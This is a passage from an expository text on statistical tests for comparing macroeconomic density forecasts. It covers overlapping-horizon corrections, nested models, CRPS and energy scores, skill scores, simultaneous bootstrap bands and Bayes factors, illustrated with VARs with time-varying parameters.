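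The null hypothesis is that both models are equally far from the true density in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007) note in *Comparing Density Forecast Models* that the economist can test this without knowing the true density.

Like the fluctuation test, this test cannot confirm a lead that comes from a single quarter, because its t-ratio is then only about 1. Chan and Qi report no standard errors for common volatility's one-quarter-ahead lead of 1.01 over Cholesky volatility. With 57 independent quarters, that lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the quarterly differences had a standard deviation below about 3.9.

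### Overlapping forecasts

Errors in four-quarter-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters come from many of the same shocks. The error in a forecast made at the end of 2009 for the last quarter of 2010 reflects the shocks in all four quarters of 2010. The error in the next forecast, for the first quarter of 2011, reflects three of those shocks and one new one. If all four shocks count equally, as they do when quarterly growth is unpredictable and the forecast is for growth over the whole year, the errors have autocorrelations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at one, two and three quarters. Beyond that the autocorrelations are zero, so the formula stops at $h-1$ covariances.

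The score differences have the same autocorrelations if, for example, both forecasts are normal with the same variance and a constant gap between their means. The long-run variance in the example is then

$$\omega^2=9\,\big(1+2\,(0.75+0.5+0.25)\big)=36$$

which is four times the ordinary variance. The standard error doubles to 0.79, and the t-ratio falls to 0.63. The 57 overlapping quarters give as precise an average as about 14 independent ones.

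The overlap matters less if the forecasts differ in width rather than centre. The score differences then depend on squared errors. If the errors are normal, the autocorrelations of their squares are 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06 at the first three lags, and the t-ratio is 0.76. The overlap also matters less when forecasting growth in the fourth quarter alone, because the earliest shocks have usually faded by then.

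One quarter ahead, forecasts do not overlap and the formula includes no covariances, but differences in scores can still be correlated from one quarter to the next. Harvey and colleagues note that changing volatility in the forecast errors adds autocorrelation, so the formula needs more lags. Volatile quarters tend to cluster in macroeconomic data, so treating one-quarter-ahead scores as independent may also be too optimistic.

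### Short windows and nested models

The t-ratio rejects too often in short windows. A standard correction from 1997, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, replaces $\sqrt N$ with

$$\sqrt{N+1-2h+\frac{h(h-1)}{N}}$$

and takes critical values from a Student t distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom. With 57 forecasts at four quarters ahead, this lowers the t-ratio from 0.63 to 0.59 and raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.00, so it changes little.

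The estimated long-run variance can also be negative, in which case there is no t-ratio. In simulations with squared errors six steps ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and more than 40% of the time with eight, but rarely with 64. An economist who tested only the 17 quarters since 2020 could easily get a negative estimate. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this makes the t-ratio infinite, so the test always rejects. The Bartlett kernel estimator is never negative because it gives less weight to the covariances. With three lags, it would multiply the variance in the example by only 2.75 instead of four. Harvey and colleagues got the best results for longer horizons from a test by Coroneo and Iacone, which uses a different variance estimator with critical values adjusted to it.

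The usual critical values can be wrong when one model is nested in the other, meaning that it is a special case of it. For example, a VAR with constant parameters is nested in a VAR whose parameters can drift. If the extra flexibility is useless, the two models' forecasts become more alike as data accumulate, and both $\bar d$ and $\hat\omega$ shrink towards zero. Their ratio then may not follow the normal distribution that the critical values assume.

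*Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) describes two approaches to inference. The first, based on West (1996), tests whether the models would forecast equally well if their parameters were known, and it requires special critical values for nested models. The second, from Giacomini and White (2006), tests whether the forecasts are equally good given the errors in the estimated parameters. With a rolling window those errors never disappear, so the ordinary t-ratio is valid for nested models too. This justification does not apply to an expanding window, which many comparisons of large VARs use.

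In a forum thread titled *DMARIANO*, one of the survey's authors writes that a bootstrap was the most accurate method in their simulations and that the ordinary test was modestly less reliable. At short horizons the ordinary test is conservative, so if it favours the larger model, that model is probably better. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the t-ratio. Economists can use their test without first establishing whether the models overlap.

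### The CRPS and the energy score

These tests work for any score, and many forecasters prefer one that does not require a density. For a single series, the most common choice is the CRPS. If $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function, $y$ is the outcome, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

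A lower CRPS is better. The first term on the right is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome, and the second adjusts for the forecast's own spread. Suppose a forecast puts equal probability on growth of 0%, 1% and 2%, and the outcome is 1%. The average distance to the outcome is 0.67, and the average distance between two independent draws is 0.89. Subtracting half the second from the first gives a CRPS of $0.67-0.44=0.22$. A forecast that puts all its probability on one value has a CRPS equal to its absolute error.

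The energy score replaces the absolute value with the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, each with one coordinate per series:

$$\text{ES}=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

An economist can estimate both terms from simulated outcomes, so she can score forecasts from models whose density she cannot write down. She can also score forecasts for panels with an exact identity among the series, where the log score does not work.

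Forecasters have long complained that the energy score changes little when a forecast gets the correlation wrong. The table shows how much it changes for two standard normal series with a true correlation of 0.8, when the forecast for each series alone is correct.

| Forecast correlation | Change in expected log score (higher is better) | Change in expected energy score (lower is better) | Change in sum of the two CRPS |
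|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.51 | +2.9% | 0 |
| −0.8 | −3.56 | +10.2% | 0 |

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, cite a similar result by Pinson and Tastu, in which forecasting zero correlation when the true correlation was perfect changed the energy score by only 7%. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* also found a weak response, a 5% change, when the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3. Yet Alexander and colleagues report that the simulations in that paper still favoured the energy score. A small percentage change does not by itself make a score poor at distinguishing forecasts, because the score may also vary little from quarter to quarter.

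In their own simulations, they fitted eight models to daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, with eight series in each dataset, then treated each model in turn as the truth and checked how well different scores identified it. A third score, the variogram score, compares the forecast and actual gaps between pairs of series. It did best overall when it used the square root of each gap. Its serious weakness is that it misses an error that is the same for every series. If a model forecasts every series one percentage point too high, the gaps between series do not change, so the score does not change either.

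The energy score is much less sensitive to outliers than the log score. If forty uncorrelated series all miss by four standard deviations in one quarter, the 57-quarter average log score falls by the 5.6 points calculated earlier, but the average energy score rises by only about 7%.

Changing the units of a series can also change how the energy score ranks models, but not how the log score ranks them. For example, expressing GDP growth at an annual rate multiplies its errors by about four, which gives GDP more influence on the energy score. An economist who uses the energy score for a mixed panel should therefore standardise the series or choose the units deliberately.

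### Why log scores have no percentage gains

Forecasters often report energy scores as a percentage improvement over a benchmark, called a skill score:

$$\text{Skill}=1-\frac{\text{average score of the model}}{\text{average score of the benchmark}}$$

Measuring how close a forecast is to perfect requires a score with a natural zero. A perfect forecast, which puts all its probability on the outcome, has an energy score of zero, so halving the score closes half the gap to a perfect forecast. Under the log score, a perfect forecast would have infinite density at the outcome, so the score has no finite best value to measure from.

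The formula can even reverse the ranking. Suppose two models have average log scores of −1.3 and −2.3. With the signs changed so that lower is better, the scores are 1.3 and 2.3, and the first model appears 43% better. Expressing one growth rate as a fraction instead of a percentage raises both log scores by 4.6. The sign-changed scores become −3.3 and −2.3, and the first model now appears 43% worse, although the forecasts are the same.

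The one-point difference is the same in both units. Pohle and colleagues therefore exclude the log score from their skill scores but allow it in confidence intervals for differences. Economists who want a percentage can report the density ratio instead.

### Do time-varying parameters help?

Pohle and colleagues use skill scores to compare two VARs for US real GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. One follows a 2005 model by Primiceri, in which the coefficients and the covariance matrix of the shocks drift over time, while the other keeps both constant. Each has two lags and uses a rolling window of 120 quarters from FRED-QD, the first 48 to set the prior and the other 72 for the main estimation. They score forecasts one to eight quarters ahead over 116 quarters, from 1991 to 2019, using squared errors for the mean forecasts and the energy score for the density forecasts.

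The table shows the improvement from time-varying parameters, with 90% confidence bands. The last column gives the number of results each band has to cover at once.

| Forecast | Estimated gain | 90% band | Results covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all series and horizons | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18.0% | 1 |
| Density, all series and horizons | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% | 1 |
| Mean, all series, one quarter ahead | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% | 8 |
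| Density, all series, one quarter ahead | About 15% | 5.6% to 23.8% | 8 |
| Density, all series, two quarters ahead | About 15% | 4.9% to 24.2% | 8 |
| Density, GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 4.9% | −3.9% to 13.7% | 24 |
| Density, federal funds rate, one quarter ahead | 33.2% | 16.3% to 50.2% | 24 |

(The results for single series use the CRPS.)

Neither overall gain is significant, since both bands include zero. The joint density gain starts near 15% and shrinks at longer horizons, and its bands exclude zero only up to the third quarter. Among single series, the gain for the federal funds rate is clear one and two quarters ahead, but the gain for GDP growth could be zero even one quarter ahead.

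Pohle and colleagues conclude that the gains are larger and less uncertain for density forecasts than for mean forecasts. The comparison of uncertainty is misleading, because squared errors are in squared units, unlike the energy score. Taking the square root of the ratio of squared errors puts the two measures on a similar scale. The overall band for the mean forecasts then runs from −7.0% to 9.4%, about as wide as the band for the density forecasts. The overall density gain is still larger, at 6.2% against 0.9% for the mean forecasts.

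The comparison also combines the effects of drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility, because the benchmark has neither. One quarter ahead, the root mean squared error of the mean forecasts fell by 7%, so better-centred forecasts may explain about half of the density gain. The rest probably comes from the width and shape of the forecasts. A third model with constant coefficients and stochastic volatility would separate the two effects.

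### Bands for eight horizons at once

A pointwise band gives each horizon its own 90% interval. If the estimates at eight horizons were independent, all eight intervals would contain the true gains only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). A reader looking for the horizons where a model wins is therefore likely to be misled by at least one interval. A simultaneous band is wide enough to contain all eight true gains with 90% probability.

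Both kinds of band have the form

$$\text{estimated gain}\;\pm\;c\times\text{standard error}$$

and differ only in $c$. The pointwise value is 1.64. The Bonferroni band divides the 10% error probability equally among the eight horizons, which raises $c$ to 2.50. The sup-t band sets $c$ by the distribution of the largest of the eight errors, each measured in standard errors. It is narrower than the Bonferroni band when the errors at different horizons are positively correlated.

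Pohle and colleagues estimate the standard errors with a moving block bootstrap, which resamples the quarterly scores without re-estimating the models.

1. Arrange the scores in 116 rows, one per quarter, with both models' scores at all eight horizons in each row.
2. Form every block of nine consecutive rows, which gives 108 overlapping blocks.
3. Draw 13 blocks at random with replacement, join them and drop the last row, to get an artificial sample of 116 quarters.
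4. Compute the gain at each horizon in this sample.
5. Repeat many times, and use the standard deviation of the gains at each horizon as its standard error.

Resampling blocks of nine quarters preserves most of the correlation over time, which resampling single quarters would destroy. Keeping each row together preserves the correlation between horizons. In this application, allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the pointwise band, as it did in the example with 57 quarters.

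Even these bands can be too narrow. Pohle and colleagues simulated scores with known gains and counted how often 90% bands contained all the true gains. The table shows the results for four gains and 100 observations, with a correlation of 0.3 between the shocks to different scores.

| Autocorrelation of scores | Pointwise, single quarters | Pointwise, blocks | Sup-t, blocks | Bonferroni, blocks |
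|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 61% | 81% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 59% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 52% | 74% | 75% |

The bootstrap underestimates the variance of persistent scores. Pohle and colleagues therefore recommend the Bonferroni band for time series, because its extra width offsets part of the error. Even so, the band's coverage fell to 66% with 24 gains and an autocorrelation of 0.6. If the macroeconomic scores are that persistent, the band for eight horizons probably contains all the true gains only 70% to 75% of the time. The result for the third quarter is therefore less secure than the 90% label implies.

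### Comparing several models or all horizons together

Ten models form 45 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would find a difference in about two pairs on average. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011 and Hiraki and colleagues used, avoids this by testing all the models together. The economist tests whether the models are equally accurate, removes the worst one if the test rejects, and repeats this with the remaining models until the test no longer rejects. The models that remain form the set, and a large set means that the data are not informative enough to distinguish between them.

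Quaedvlieg's 2021 multi-horizon test compares two models over several horizons at once. One version tests whether a model is better at every horizon, and the other tests whether it is better on a weighted average of them. The distinction would matter for Joshua Chan's panel of 30 series. Cholesky volatility scored 3.02 points a quarter higher than common volatility at one quarter ahead but 9.66 lower at four, so neither specification was better at both horizons in that sample. Common volatility was better on an equally weighted average, but Cholesky volatility would be better if the one-quarter horizon had more than about 76% of the weight.

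### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that these tests are unnecessary. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts, the sum of the score differences is the log of the predictive Bayes factor, so it already measures the evidence. In the 57-quarter example, A's total lead of 28.5 points multiplies the odds in its favour by about two trillion, although the t-ratio for the same data is 1.26.

The Bayes factor compares the probabilities of the data under A and under B. If one of them generated the data, a lead of 28.5 points is overwhelming evidence that it was A. The t-ratio measures the evidence that A's average lead would persist in new data, without assuming that either model is true.

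The example itself suggests that neither is true. If A had generated the data, the expected ratio of B's density to A's would be exactly one:

$$E_A\!\left[e^{-d_t}\right]=\int p_A(y)\,\frac{p_B(y)}{p_A(y)}\,dy=1$$

If A is true and the differences are roughly normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mu=\sigma^2/2$. With a standard deviation of 3, A's average lead should therefore be about 4.5 points a quarter if A is true and −4.5 if B is true. The actual lead of 0.5 is ten standard errors from 4.5, the nearer value.

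When both models are wrong, Bayes factors can strongly favour one even if neither is better. Suppose the two are equally far from the truth, and the quarterly differences are independent with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3. After 57 quarters, the total difference has a standard deviation of 22.6 points, so the Bayes factor would favour one of the models by more than 100 to 1 in about 84% of such samples. This is also a reason to be wary of Bayesian model averaging, which forecast worse than equal weights in Amisano and Geweke's comparison.

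A significance test is a poor way to choose between two models. An insignificant result does not show that they are equally good, and a forecaster who has to pick one should normally pick the one with the higher score. If she starts with no view about the average difference and uses the standard errors calculated above, the probability that A is really better is about 90% with independent quarters and 74% with overlapping ones.
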